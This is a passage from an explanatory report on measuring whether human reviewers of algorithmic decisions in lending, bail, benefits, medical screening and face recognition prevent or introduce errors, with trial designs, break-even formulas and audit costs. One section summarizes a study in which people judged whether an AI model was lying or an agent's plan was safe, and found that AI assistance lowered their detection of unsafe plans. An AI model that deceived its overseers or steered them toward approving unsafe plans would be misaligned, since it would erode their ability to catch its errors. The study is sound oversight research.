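To find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, the lender can give loans to some of them. Reviewers examine every application as usual and record their decisions. A computer then picks 50 of the 1,000 refusals at random, and those applicants get the loans that the algorithm had approved.

If 15 of the 50 (30%) default, the refusals prevented about 300 errors, give or take 130, and introduced about 700. Even at the favourable end of that range, they introduced more errors than they prevented (570 against 430). The algorithm approved about 750 people who would default (the 450 who did and the 300 whom reviewers stopped), so the reviewers' capture rate for wrong approvals is about 40%, and probably between 27% and 49%.

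Letting some refusals through requires far fewer risky loans than withholding review at random. If the lender dropped review for half of its 10,000 applications, it could estimate the number of prevented errors to within about 90, but roughly 150 loans that reviewers would have stopped would end in default. Letting 100 refusals through gives about the same precision with about 30 such defaults. When review is withheld at random, most of the affected applications are ones the reviewer would have approved anyway.

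A few details affect whether the result is reliable:

- The reviewer shouldn't know in advance which refusals the computer will reverse, or she may take less care with them.
- The borrower should get the loan on the algorithm's terms, since a higher interest rate could itself cause a default.
- The staff who collect payments shouldn't know which loans are part of the test.

The lender can reverse a larger share of refusals for small loans than for large ones, as long as it records the odds of reversal and weights the results accordingly. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on the risk of very large losses, suggests choosing cases by how much uncertainty each outcome would remove relative to the cost of revealing it.

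Some lenders already run tests like this by approving a small random share of the applicants they would normally refuse, and some payment-fraud teams let through a few of the payments their systems would block. These tests often reverse the software's refusals instead of a person's, in which case they show how many good customers the model turns away, not how well reviewers correct it. The car parts retailer and Zalando came closer to testing review when they blocked their staff's overrides at random, though they measured profits instead of errors.

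The method is slow when outcomes take a long time to appear, since it can take two years to learn whether a two-year loan was repaid. Firms also tend to exclude cases that could cause a very large loss, so the results don't cover those cases.

Many institutions can't use this method. A court can't release someone whom a judge has ordered held. If the person affected could be hurt, acting against a reviewer's judgement raises the same objections as withholding review, and even a loan can hurt someone who can't afford it. Benefit offices seldom need the method, because investigators can check whether a claimant qualified even after the office has refused the claim.

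### When a cheaper method will do

An institution can instead rely on differences in reviewers' leniency if three conditions hold. First, cases must reach reviewers by chance. Angelova and colleagues checked this by confirming that defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to which judge they got, after allowing for the time and shift. Second, reviewers must affect the outcome only through the decision itself, which fails if lenient loan officers also help borrowers to budget. Third, at least one reviewer with many cases should refuse almost nobody, so that the estimate depends little on the shape of a fitted line. Bail courts can't run the lottery, but they often meet the first and third conditions.

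A limit on hidden differences is convincing when the conclusion holds under any limit that informed people would accept, or when an earlier test supports the limit chosen. If last year's lottery found that refused applicants were six times as likely to default as borrowers, the lender has some reason to use a range around six this year. A later event is a good substitute for the hidden outcome if it is recorded for nearly everyone and the decision doesn't affect it, which is more often true of deaths than of hospital visits or other debts.

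A lender that isn't sure of the straight-line estimate can run the lottery once to check it. In the example, the straight line gives an estimate of 175 prevented errors and the lottery gives 300, plus or minus 130. Because 175 is only just within that margin, the lender should let through another hundred or so refusals before relying on the straight line.

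## Errors caught against errors introduced

Once an institution has estimated how many errors its reviewers catch and introduce, it has to decide what to report. Defenders of review tend to report the errors caught, since each catch protected someone, while critics subtract the errors introduced. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a version of this argument. A group that includes the investor Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argues that keeping people in the loop may make care worse, while 99% of physicians in a survey wanted the final say over AI recommendations.

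Counting only the errors caught can make the worse reviewer look better. In the example with 10,000 cases, the reviewer catches 80 of the 200 errors and introduces 98. Suppose her manager tells her to override only when she is fairly sure, and she then catches 40 errors and introduces 10. She catches half as many errors, but the net number she prevents rises from −18 to +30.

An institution should publish the number of errors caught and the number introduced, as well as the net. A net of −18 could also come from 2 errors caught and 20 introduced, which would affect far fewer people. The people a reviewer harms are also different from the people she helps, so the harms and benefits don't cancel out.

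### The break-even error rate

Let e be the algorithm's error rate, c the capture rate and s the spoiling rate. A share e of the provisional decisions is wrong and a share 1 − e is right, so the reviewer prevents c × e errors per case and introduces s × (1 − e):

net prevented errors per case = c × e − s × (1 − e)

Setting this to zero and solving for e gives the error rate at which review neither helps nor hurts:

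break-even error rate = s ÷ (c + s)

With c = 40% and s = 1%, this is 0.01 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.4%. The algorithm in the example is wrong in only 2% of cases, so review adds errors. The same reviewer would get very different results with other algorithms:

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors caught per 10,000 cases | Errors introduced | Net prevented errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 90 | +310 |
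| 5% | 200 | 95 | +105 |
| 2.4% | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 2% | 80 | 98 | −18 |
| 1% | 40 | 99 | −59 |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. She looks worse with a better algorithm because she has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. The better algorithm still leaves the institution with fewer wrong decisions, 159 in the bottom row compared with 690 in the top row.

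Experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations.

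The formula also applies to each group of cases separately. Suppose the algorithm has low confidence in 1,000 of the 10,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, and the other 100 errors are among the 9,000 high-confidence cases. With the same capture and spoiling rates, reviewing the low-confidence group prevents 40 errors and introduces 9, while reviewing the high-confidence group prevents 40 and introduces 89. Reviewing only the low-confidence cases therefore reduces errors by 31, whereas reviewing all the cases increases them by 18.

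*AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025) reached the same conclusion in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI's confidence was high and leave the uncertain ones to people. This works only if the algorithm's confidence predicts its errors well, which it often doesn't.

### Better algorithms leave harder errors

Reviewers probably behave differently as errors become rarer, but the table assumes they don't. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) confirms an older finding that when targets are rarer, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. In one of its studies, people missed over half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets.

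The capture and spoiling rates may therefore both fall as the algorithm improves. Suppose the error rate drops from 2% to 1%, the capture rate from 40% to 30%, and the spoiling rate from 1% to 0.5%. Review then prevents 30 errors per 10,000 cases and introduces about 50, a net of −20. If the capture and spoiling rates had not changed, the net would have been −59.

The errors that remain can also be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained people on pairs of faces from four commercial face recognition systems. Some pairs were false matches, in which a system set at a certain strictness would have declared two different people to be the same person. Reviewers caught 91.5% of the false matches that only the loosest setting let through, but 79% of those that a much stricter setting also let through.

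Edakoth and colleagues conclude that these catches reinforce the value of human review. But the reviewers also rejected 33% of the true matches. With c = 79% and s = 33%, review would reduce errors only if more than 29% of the system's matches were false. This break-even rate is too high for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose the true matches with the lowest similarity scores. Even with a spoiling rate of 3.3%, review would add errors unless more than 4% of matches were false.

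Reviewers can also improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that human–AI combinations tended to do better when people learned how their decisions had turned out. The evidence is tentative because few experiments varied the feedback directly. Still, an office that already investigates a sample of its reviewers' decisions could easily tell the reviewers what it found.

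### When some errors matter more

If a caught error is w times as bad as an introduced one, the weighted net benefit per case is w × c × e − s × (1 − e), and the break-even error rate is s ÷ (w × c + s). In the example, review does more good than harm if w is above 98 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. In face recognition, a false match might lead to a wrongful arrest, while a rejected true match might only cause a delay. If the false match is 20 times as bad, the break-even rate in the test by Edakoth and colleagues falls from 29% to about 2%.

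Weights can also make a reviewer look worse. Suppose she catches 120 late payments and introduces 98 errors, 10 of which are wrongful evictions. By a plain count she is 22 ahead. If an eviction is 20 times as bad as any of the other errors, she is 168 behind (120 − 88 − 200).

People disagree about weights, and a manager could choose one that gives the answer she wants. It is safer to publish the weight at which the conclusion changes, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did for bail, and let the public or a legislature judge whether the true weight is higher.

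An institution may also want to include what review costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simple rule for this. If q is the chance that the provisional decision is right, r the chance that the decision is wrong after review, k the cost of a review and L the loss from an error, review is worthwhile only when

q < 1 − r − k ÷ L

Here r has to include any errors the reviewer introduces. In the example, q is 98% and r is 2.18%, so review isn't worthwhile even if it is free. If the algorithm were wrong 5% of the time, review would cut the error rate from 5% to 3.95%. With a loss of $1,000 per error, each review would be worth up to $10.50.

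Using a single weight for all caught errors means assuming that reviewers catch serious errors as often as minor ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found a case where reviewers did not. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted on a scale of 0 to 100 how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. They received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person, and the researchers chose almost identical estimates from the two sources. Some participants had to accept the estimate, while others could change it.

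People who could change the estimate did so 63% of the time, and their predictions were slightly worse on average, missing by 18.0 points instead of 17.4. They changed 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 points off and 64% of the rest. Their changes averaged 9.6 points for the estimates with large errors and 11.3 points for the others.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail as an emergency brake. This is slightly too strong, because people in the study saw only the nine facts the model had used. If a pupil with a weak profile did brilliantly, the participants had no way to tell that the estimate was badly wrong.

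In *EduPanel* (2026), by contrast, experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Large errors may be easier to catch when reviewers can judge the matter for themselves. Overall, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If every objection led to a change, the break-even error rate would be about 19%.

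### What AI help does to the two counts

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI model was lying or an AI agent's plan was safe. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer was used as the group's answer. Other groups of three saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason.

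The help barely changed overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without it and 61.7% with it. But on questions that the AI got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. If people's answers had replaced the AI's, the results for every 1,000 questions would have been roughly:

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
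|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 127 | 71 |
| Errors introduced | 155 | 107 |
| Net prevented errors | −28 | −36 |

The net result is similar in both columns, although people with AI help caught far fewer errors. In a second kind of help, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and answered most of the parts in advance. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but people's accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

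The drop in the share of unsafe plans people recognised could matter more than overall accuracy. In one set of questions, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. With help, they also approved more of the safe plans. If approving an unsafe plan is much worse than rejecting a safe one, the help did more harm than good.

Shi and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the groups, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change. They also judged the AI by the answers it gave on its own, which could differ from what it suggested to people. But the drop in errors caught is large and appears with both kinds of help, so these problems alone are unlikely to explain it.

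They also tested methods for choosing between the human and the AI answer to each question. Picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or a person without help had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help, the best method for each combination did slightly worse on average than always relying on the better source. An office that plans to review only the cases its algorithm is unsure about should therefore first check that those cases contain more errors.

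AI help doesn't always make people miss more problems. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether requests for default judgments meet the legal requirements. Courts can grant these judgments when a defendant doesn't respond. People with the assistant were more accurate and over 25% faster. They raised fewer false alarms, and there was no evidence that they missed more problems. The assistant supplied citations, which may have made its claims easier to check.

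### Trusting a machine more than a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether reviewers defer to an AI simply because it is an AI. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

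When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Those who thought an AI had given it ended up about 0.3 points, or 22%, further away. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The AI label therefore mainly hurt pupils who deserved better marks, which an average over all errors could hide.

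The experiment isolates the effect of the label well, because the marks and exercises were otherwise the same. It can't show whether trusting the AI more is harmful overall, since every mark was wrong. Teachers who are reluctant to change an AI's marks might also wrongly change fewer correct ones, so an office that repeats the test with its own reviewers should include some correct decisions.

### When the algorithm gets worse

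In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

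In the first ten, the physicians were right 81% of the time, which was worse than the AI by about 9 per 100 recordings. That net of −9 implies a spoiling rate of at least 9.5%, and higher if they caught any of the AI's errors. In the last ten, none of the AI's recommendations were correct, so the physicians could not spoil any. They were right 58% of the time, which gives a capture rate of 58% and a net of +58 per 100.

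By a net count, review was therefore most valuable when the AI was useless, even though from the second ten onwards the physicians did worse with the AI than physicians did without it. An institution that could return to having people decide alone should compare review with that option as well as with the algorithm. Schlicker and colleagues propose both comparisons as possible tests of successful oversight.

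Half the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice. This didn't help them resist bad advice. On the last ten recordings, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Only six of the 48 physicians reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

The AI got worse in the same order for everyone, and the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last ten recordings, so bad advice may not be the only reason the physicians did worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the evidence so far doesn't establish how often relying on AI causes harm in routine practice.

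The results do suggest that reviewers can provide some protection when an algorithm breaks down. Suppose the algorithm in the 10,000-case example fails for one month, and 250 of that month's 833 decisions are wrong. A reviewer with the usual rates would catch 100 of those errors and introduce about 6. The net 94 errors prevented would offset about five years in which review adds a net 18 errors a year. If breakdowns happen less often than that, or if a random check of the algorithm's decisions would reveal them within days, review would add more errors than it prevents.

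### What a net count leaves out

Defenders of review can reply that it has benefits that never appear as overrides. Some of these can be measured.

One is deterrence, because a claimant who knows that a person will read her form may be less likely to lie on it, so the algorithm makes fewer wrong decisions. In the example, review would break even if it deterred only 18 wrong decisions in 10,000 cases. A trial that randomises individual cases can't detect deterrence if all claimants expect the same chance of review. An office could instead randomise whole branches, tell claimants at each one whether a person will read their forms, and investigate a random sample of claims from both groups. As the EDPS warns, reviewers might also make managers less careful about testing the algorithm, which would count against review.

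Reviewers can also explain decisions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that someone who learns how an algorithm reached its decision may be able to correct a mistake in it. An office could test this by randomly dividing refused claimants into three equal groups and counting how many wrongful refusals each group gets reversed. One group would get an explanation from a reviewer, another would get a good automatic letter, and the third would get neither. The letter group is needed because the explanation may not require a reviewer. Surveys can measure whether claimants understood the decision, but understanding a decision is a separate benefit from getting it corrected.

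Review may also make people more willing to use an accurate algorithm. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants chose the model over another person 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate, and 73% when they could change it. But changing estimates made predictions 0.6 points worse on average. The extra 7 percentage points of use would have made up for that only if the model had been almost 9 points more accurate than the other person, and the two were equally accurate.

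Accountability is the hardest of these benefits to measure. An office can record whether a named person gives reasons for each decision, how quickly that person corrects a mistake, and whether anyone compensates the victim. These records don't show whether the right person is answering for the decision. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that putting a doctor in charge of checking an AI shifts responsibility for its safety from the developers to the doctor.

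They describe a doctor who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is harmless, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If she overrides the AI, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient may suffer if she is wrong. If she follows it, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. This pressure could lead doctors to accept false alarms they would otherwise have caught, so how an institution assigns blame may change the capture rate.

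In the example, human review leads to 18 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 people. Some argue that people are owed a review whatever its accuracy, and counting errors can't settle that argument.

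## How many cases are needed, and what they cost

The most damaging errors, such as wrongful evictions, are often so rare that a small court cannot count enough of them to judge its reviewers. A large lender sees enough cases within months, and a mid-sized agency can often use a design that needs fewer cases.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an algorithm makes a serious error in 1 case per 1,000 and review halves that. To confirm this by withholding review at random, an institution needs n cases in each arm. Let p₁ be the error rate in the automatic arm and p₂ the rate in the review arm. Chance makes the measured difference vary around the true one, with a standard error of

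√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

The usual 5% test treats a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the trial to pass that test 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% *power*, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, n is about 47,000, so the trial needs about 94,000 cases. On average, the automatic arm would have 47 serious errors and the review arm would have about 24.

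If the algorithm were wrong in 2% of cases and review halved that, 2,300 cases per arm would be enough, with about 46 errors in the arm without review and 23 in the arm with it. When errors are rarer, a trial therefore needs more cases but about the same number of errors. To show that review halves errors, it has to leave about 24 people with an error that review would have prevented, however rare errors are.

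Detecting a small effect takes many more cases than detecting a large one. The reviewer in the 10,000-case example raises the error rate from 2.00% to 2.18%, and a trial would need about 99,000 cases per arm to detect that increase, which is 20 years of the institution's work. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that if showing judges the algorithm's advice in bail cases changed the error rate by one percentage point, a trial with 5,000 cases would have only a 7% chance of detecting the change. By their formula, an 80% chance of detection requires about 190,000 cases for a one-point change and 7,700 for a five-point change.

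The precision of the capture rate estimate depends on how many true errors the institution finds, whether or not reviewers caught them. If c is the capture rate and k is the number of true errors, the margin of error is 1.96 × √[c(1 − c) ÷ k]. When the capture rate is near 50%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 96 true errors. At 1 error per 1,000 cases, finding that many means investigating about 96,000 cases.

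Finding no errors also puts an upper limit on the plausible error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. This is the *rule of three*. By this rule, an audit that finds no errors in 300 cases is still consistent with an error rate of up to 1%. Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 case per 1,000 takes 3,000 cases with no serious errors. Even if the true rate were half that, an audit of 3,000 cases would find none only 22% of the time.

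### Ways to need fewer cases

The largest saving usually comes from comparing the algorithm's decision with the final one in the same case and investigating only the overrides. The number of cases needed is then about

2.8² × (share of cases with a prevented error + share with an introduced error) ÷ (difference between those shares)²

For the reviewer who prevents 80 errors and introduces 98, this method needs about 43,000 cases instead of 198,000, and investigators would examine only about 770 overrides. For serious errors, suppose she prevents 6 per 10,000 cases and introduces 1, which again halves the rate. Then about 22,000 cases are enough, and if she overrides 1.8% of all decisions, investigators would examine about 390 overrides. The method works only if investigators can tell which overrides were right, so it doesn't help a lender whose reviewers refuse loans.

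An institution that also wants to count missed errors can audit high-risk cases at a higher rate than others and reweight the results. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions, 100 of them seriously wrong, and can afford 4,000 audits. The 10,000 cases with the highest risk scores contain 80 of the errors.

| | Cases | Serious errors | Audited | Errors found, on average | Each one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
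| High-risk | 10,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 16 | 5 |
| Other | 90,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.44 | 45 |

Weighted this way, the estimate averages 16 × 5 + 0.44 × 45 = 100, the true number. Without the weights, the lender would report an error rate four times too high. A simple random sample of 4,000 cases would contain only about 4 errors, and the lender would need to audit about 7,700 cases at random to get an estimate as precise as the weighted one.

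The low-risk group remains the main source of uncertainty. The audit will often find no errors in that group, but by the rule of three it could still contain as many as 135. If the score doesn't predict errors, oversampling high-risk cases gives a less precise estimate than a simple random sample would.

Milder errors can serve as a secondary measure because they are more common. An office that can't wait for 94,000 cases could use about 4,600 to test whether review halves its overall error rate of 2%. It should report that result separately and not assume that serious errors fell too. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people corrected badly wrong estimates no more often than other estimates.

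The office could also plant known errors among its reviewers' cases and correct any the reviewers miss before those decisions take effect. Planting 96 errors would let it estimate the capture rate to within about 10 percentage points without having to search for real errors. But adding them to 10,000 cases that already contain 10 serious errors would make such errors about ten times as common, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common than when they are rare. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so the result is best treated as an upper limit.

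Several institutions can pool their cases. EDITH, a British breast screening trial, plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025). It compares standard reading by two experts with two ways of using AI, with 1 cancer per 1,000 women set as the smallest important difference. If screening found 5 cancers per 1,000 in one arm and 6 in another, the formula would give a sample size of about 86,000 women per arm. EDITH plans about 220,000 per arm, and the extra women allow comparisons between AI products and between groups of women. At least one person still reads every mammogram, so even this trial won't measure the total effect of human review.

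Every EDITH centre uses all three procedures, so a centre with unusually good readers doesn't favour one arm. But the pooled result is an average, so it may be wrong for any particular centre.

A trial can stop early if its results are clear. The 94,000-case trial could test its results once at the halfway point, with a stricter threshold of 2.8 standard errors, and leave the final threshold almost unchanged at 1.98. It would stop halfway about one time in five if review halves serious errors, and about two times in three if review prevents three quarters of them. This saves little when outcomes take two years to appear, because the institution may have enrolled everyone before it can run the halfway test.

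### Few reviewers and easy cases

The formulas so far treat each case as a separate piece of evidence. Cases that the same reviewer handles resemble one another, because a careless reviewer is careless in many of them. Suppose each reviewer decides m cases, each result has variance σ², and any two results from the same reviewer have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is the m separate variances plus a shared part for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

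mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the reviewer's average:

(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which the required number of cases grows. For yes-or-no results, ρ is the variance of the reviewers' true rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate.

If capture rates average 50% but vary between reviewers with a standard deviation of 15 points, then ρ = 0.15² ÷ 0.25 = 0.09. With 20 reviewers, the institution needs about 154 true errors instead of 96 to get within 10 points. With eight, no number of cases is enough, because differences between reviewers alone produce a margin of error of 1.96 × 15 ÷ √8 = 10.4 points. These requirements apply if the institution wants an estimate that also holds for future staff. If it cares only about these eight people, 96 errors are enough. The interim data from Dane County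 cover a single judge, so they are little help in estimating other judges' capture rates, and adding more of her cases wouldn't change that.

The design effect is largest when a trial assigns whole offices to one arm, but EDITH assigns clinic days, which are much smaller groups. If centres' true detection rates vary by about 1 per 1,000 around an average of 5, ρ is about 0.0002. If EDITH assigned whole centres, each with 22,000 women, the design effect would be 5.4, and 660,000 women would provide as much information as about 120,000 women assigned individually. With the same ρ and 40 women per clinic day, the design effect is only 1.01.

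A trial that randomises individual decisions avoids most of this loss, which may be why researchers use so few people in such trials. In the review by Wang and Baiocchi, the median number of decision-makers was 27.5 in trials that randomised individual decisions and 100.5 in trials that randomised the decision-makers themselves. The median number of decisions per person was 51 and 25 respectively. Both kinds of trial are usually too small to detect a reduction in rare errors. A trial with 100 people who make 25 decisions each could detect a halving of the error rate only if the rate started at about 3.7% or more.

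Including cases that nobody would question also raises the number needed, because they dilute the effect of review. Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are hard. The algorithm gets 110 of the hard cases wrong, and review halves that number. It also gets 90 of the 9,000 easy cases wrong, and reviewers never change those. Over all cases, review cuts the error rate from 2.0% to 1.45%, and a trial needs about 8,800 cases per arm to detect the difference. Among hard cases alone, the rate falls from 11% to 5.5%, and about 390 cases per arm are enough.

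The agency would then withhold review from 390 people instead of 8,800. But before it draws lots, it has to identify the hard cases, for example by the algorithm's confidence in each one. It can't use overrides to define them, because there are no overrides in the automatic arm.

### What the work costs

Expert investigation is usually the largest expense, and American benefit programmes publish figures on the time and money it takes. According to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement A* (2024), state staff who audit unemployment benefits review 47,164 cases a year and spend an average of 8.4 hours on each. Paid claims take 10.2 hours and denials about 6.7. At $58.13 an hour, the staff time costs $23.0 million a year, or about $488 a case. The time claimants and employers spend answering questions, which the department values at $9.5 million, brings the total to about $690 a case.

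The figure for the SNAP food-benefit programme is almost the same. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that states spend 8.4 hours on each of 46,418 cases: 3 hours reading the file, 3.5 on a field investigation, half an hour on an interview, and the rest comparing and analysing what they find. FNS, which runs SNAP, adds about an hour for reporting the findings. Second opinions are also a major expense, since federal staff recheck about 25,000 of the roughly 50,000 cases that states review each year (USDA, 2023).

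At $488 a case, fully investigating 96,000 cases to estimate a capture rate would cost about $47 million, twice what all the states spend on their unemployment audits. Investigating 390 overrides would cost about $190,000. A lender may pay far less, because its own accounts show who repaid.

Skipping the harder parts of an investigation saves money but can bias the result. The unemployment programme's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* reports that investigators found errors in 25% of paid claims where the claimant didn't respond and in 14% of those where the claimant did. An audit that left out the claimants who didn't respond would have put the error rate at 14% instead of 16%.

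The other costs vary more with the design:

- *Reviewer time.* Withholding review saves money. If a review takes ten minutes, leaving out 47,000 reviews saves about 7,800 hours, worth roughly $455,000 at the wage above. Independent double review adds hours instead.
- *Data linkage.* The computer and database at the national office of the unemployment programme cost about $338,000 a year, or $7 a case. The labour costs more: coding, entering, checking and sending the data take over a third of the time that states spend on a paid claim.
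- *Legal and ethics approval.* The British government announced EDITH in February 2025, and an ethics committee approved it nine months later. Approval is largely a fixed cost, so it is a heavier burden on a study of 500 cases than on one of 500,000.
- *Harm in the weaker arm.* About 24 people suffer serious errors that review would have prevented. If the result persuades an institution with 500,000 cases a year to keep reviewers it would otherwise have dropped, it prevents 250 such errors a year. An agency with 10,000 cases would prevent 5 a year and need almost five years to make up for the harm.
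- *Delay.* EDITH planned to enrol women from May 2026 to November 2028 and then follow them for more than three years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Those results are unlikely before late 2031, by which time the AI products will probably have changed.

Large trials can be cheap per person when they use routine services. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) puts public funding for EDITH at £11 million, or about £17 per woman. The figure is presumably this low because the health service pays for the screening anyway. In the United States, the PRISM trial has a $16 million award to study the use of AI in reading hundreds of thousands of mammograms in five states, according to UC Davis Health (2025).

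### Designs by size of institution

The table compares a large lender or screening programme that decides 500,000 cases a year, an agency that decides 10,000 and a court that decides 500. It shows how long each would take to collect enough cases, not counting any follow-up. It assumes 80% power where there is a difference to detect, and a cost of $488 for each case that investigators have to examine.

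| Design and what it can show | Cases | Large programme | Agency | Small court | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold review: serious errors halved from 1 per 1,000 | 94,000 | 10 weeks | 9 years | 188 years | $46 million |
| Judge the overrides: the same result | 22,000 | 16 days | 2 years | 44 years | $190,000 |
| Withhold review: all errors halved from 2% | 4,600 | 3 days | 6 months | 9 years | $2.3 million |
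| Randomise the advice: error rate changes by 5 points | 7,700 | 6 days | 9 months | 15 years | $3.8 million |
| Reanalyse records: full review prevents 58 errors per 10,000 cases | 31,000 | 3 weeks of records | 3 years of records | 63 years of records | $15 million |
| Investigate everything: capture rate for serious errors, within 10 points | 96,000 | 10 weeks | 10 years | 192 years | $47 million |
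| Random audit that finds no errors: error rate below 1% | 300 | Hours | 11 days | 7 months | $146,000 |

Investigation costs almost nothing if a register or the institution's own records already show the outcomes. The reanalysis row uses the earlier example of an office that reviews most hard cases and few easy ones.

Rarity is not an obstacle for the large programme. Trials have already reached these sizes, with 31,301 women in Córdoba, 105,934 in Sweden's MASAI and about 2 million applications at the American car lender. The programme's main difficulties are the law, the harm and the wait for outcomes. Although it could collect enough cases in 16 days, it should spread them over several months, because such a short trial would reflect whatever was unusual about those days.

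The agency should normally start with its overrides. It can use two years of them to find out whether review halves serious errors, for less than half of the $443,000 an average state spends each year on its unemployment audit. The agency is unlikely to get a precise capture rate for serious errors, because an average state audits 907 unemployment cases a year, and those would contain about one error of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

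An audit isn't much cheaper for a small office than for a large one, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases investigators examine, not their share of the caseload. The unemployment programme accordingly has its ten smallest states audit at least 360 paid claims a year and the others at least 480. The Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023) ties each state's SNAP sample to its caseload and allows states to claim back audit costs. Small offices probably need some outside funding of this kind to measure anything well.

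### What a small institution can learn

A court with 500 cases a year can detect only large effects. With two years of cases split into two equal groups, it could detect a fall in the error rate from 20% to about 13%. It can also check cheaply whether its reviewers open the evidence and how long they spend on each case. It could ask them to decide old cases with clear right answers, though people may take more care in a test. If a rule determines the right answer, the court can investigate every decision from one year, which eliminates sampling error for that year but provides less information about the next.

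Such a court might see a rare serious error only once in two years, so for those errors it has to join a larger study or use an estimate from elsewhere. In about nine months, twenty similar courts could together collect the 7,700 cases needed for a trial of the algorithm's advice.

An institution that borrows estimates from elsewhere should take the capture and spoiling rates and combine them with its own algorithm's error rate. Borrowing a net figure would be misleading, because reviewers who reduce errors when the algorithm is poor can add errors when it is good. The estimates should also come from an institution where reviewers see similar information and handle a similar number of cases, and where the algorithm makes similar kinds of error.

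Even a precise estimate borrowed from other institutions has limited weight, because institutions differ. If capture rates average 50% across institutions with a standard deviation of 15 points, that average carries about as much weight as 10 errors an office observes itself (0.25 ÷ 0.15² − 1 ≈ 10). Suppose the office has found 10 true errors, 4 of which its reviewers caught. Its own data give a capture rate of 40%, plus or minus 30 points. Adding the borrowed average, counted as 5 catches in 10 errors, gives (5 + 4) ÷ 20 = 45%, plus or minus about 21 points.

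Once an office has found 100 true errors in its own cases, a figure borrowed from other institutions hardly matters. Until then, borrowing one is sensible if several similar institutions have measured their reviewers and got similar results. If only one has, nobody knows how much institutions vary, so the office can't tell how far to trust the figure.
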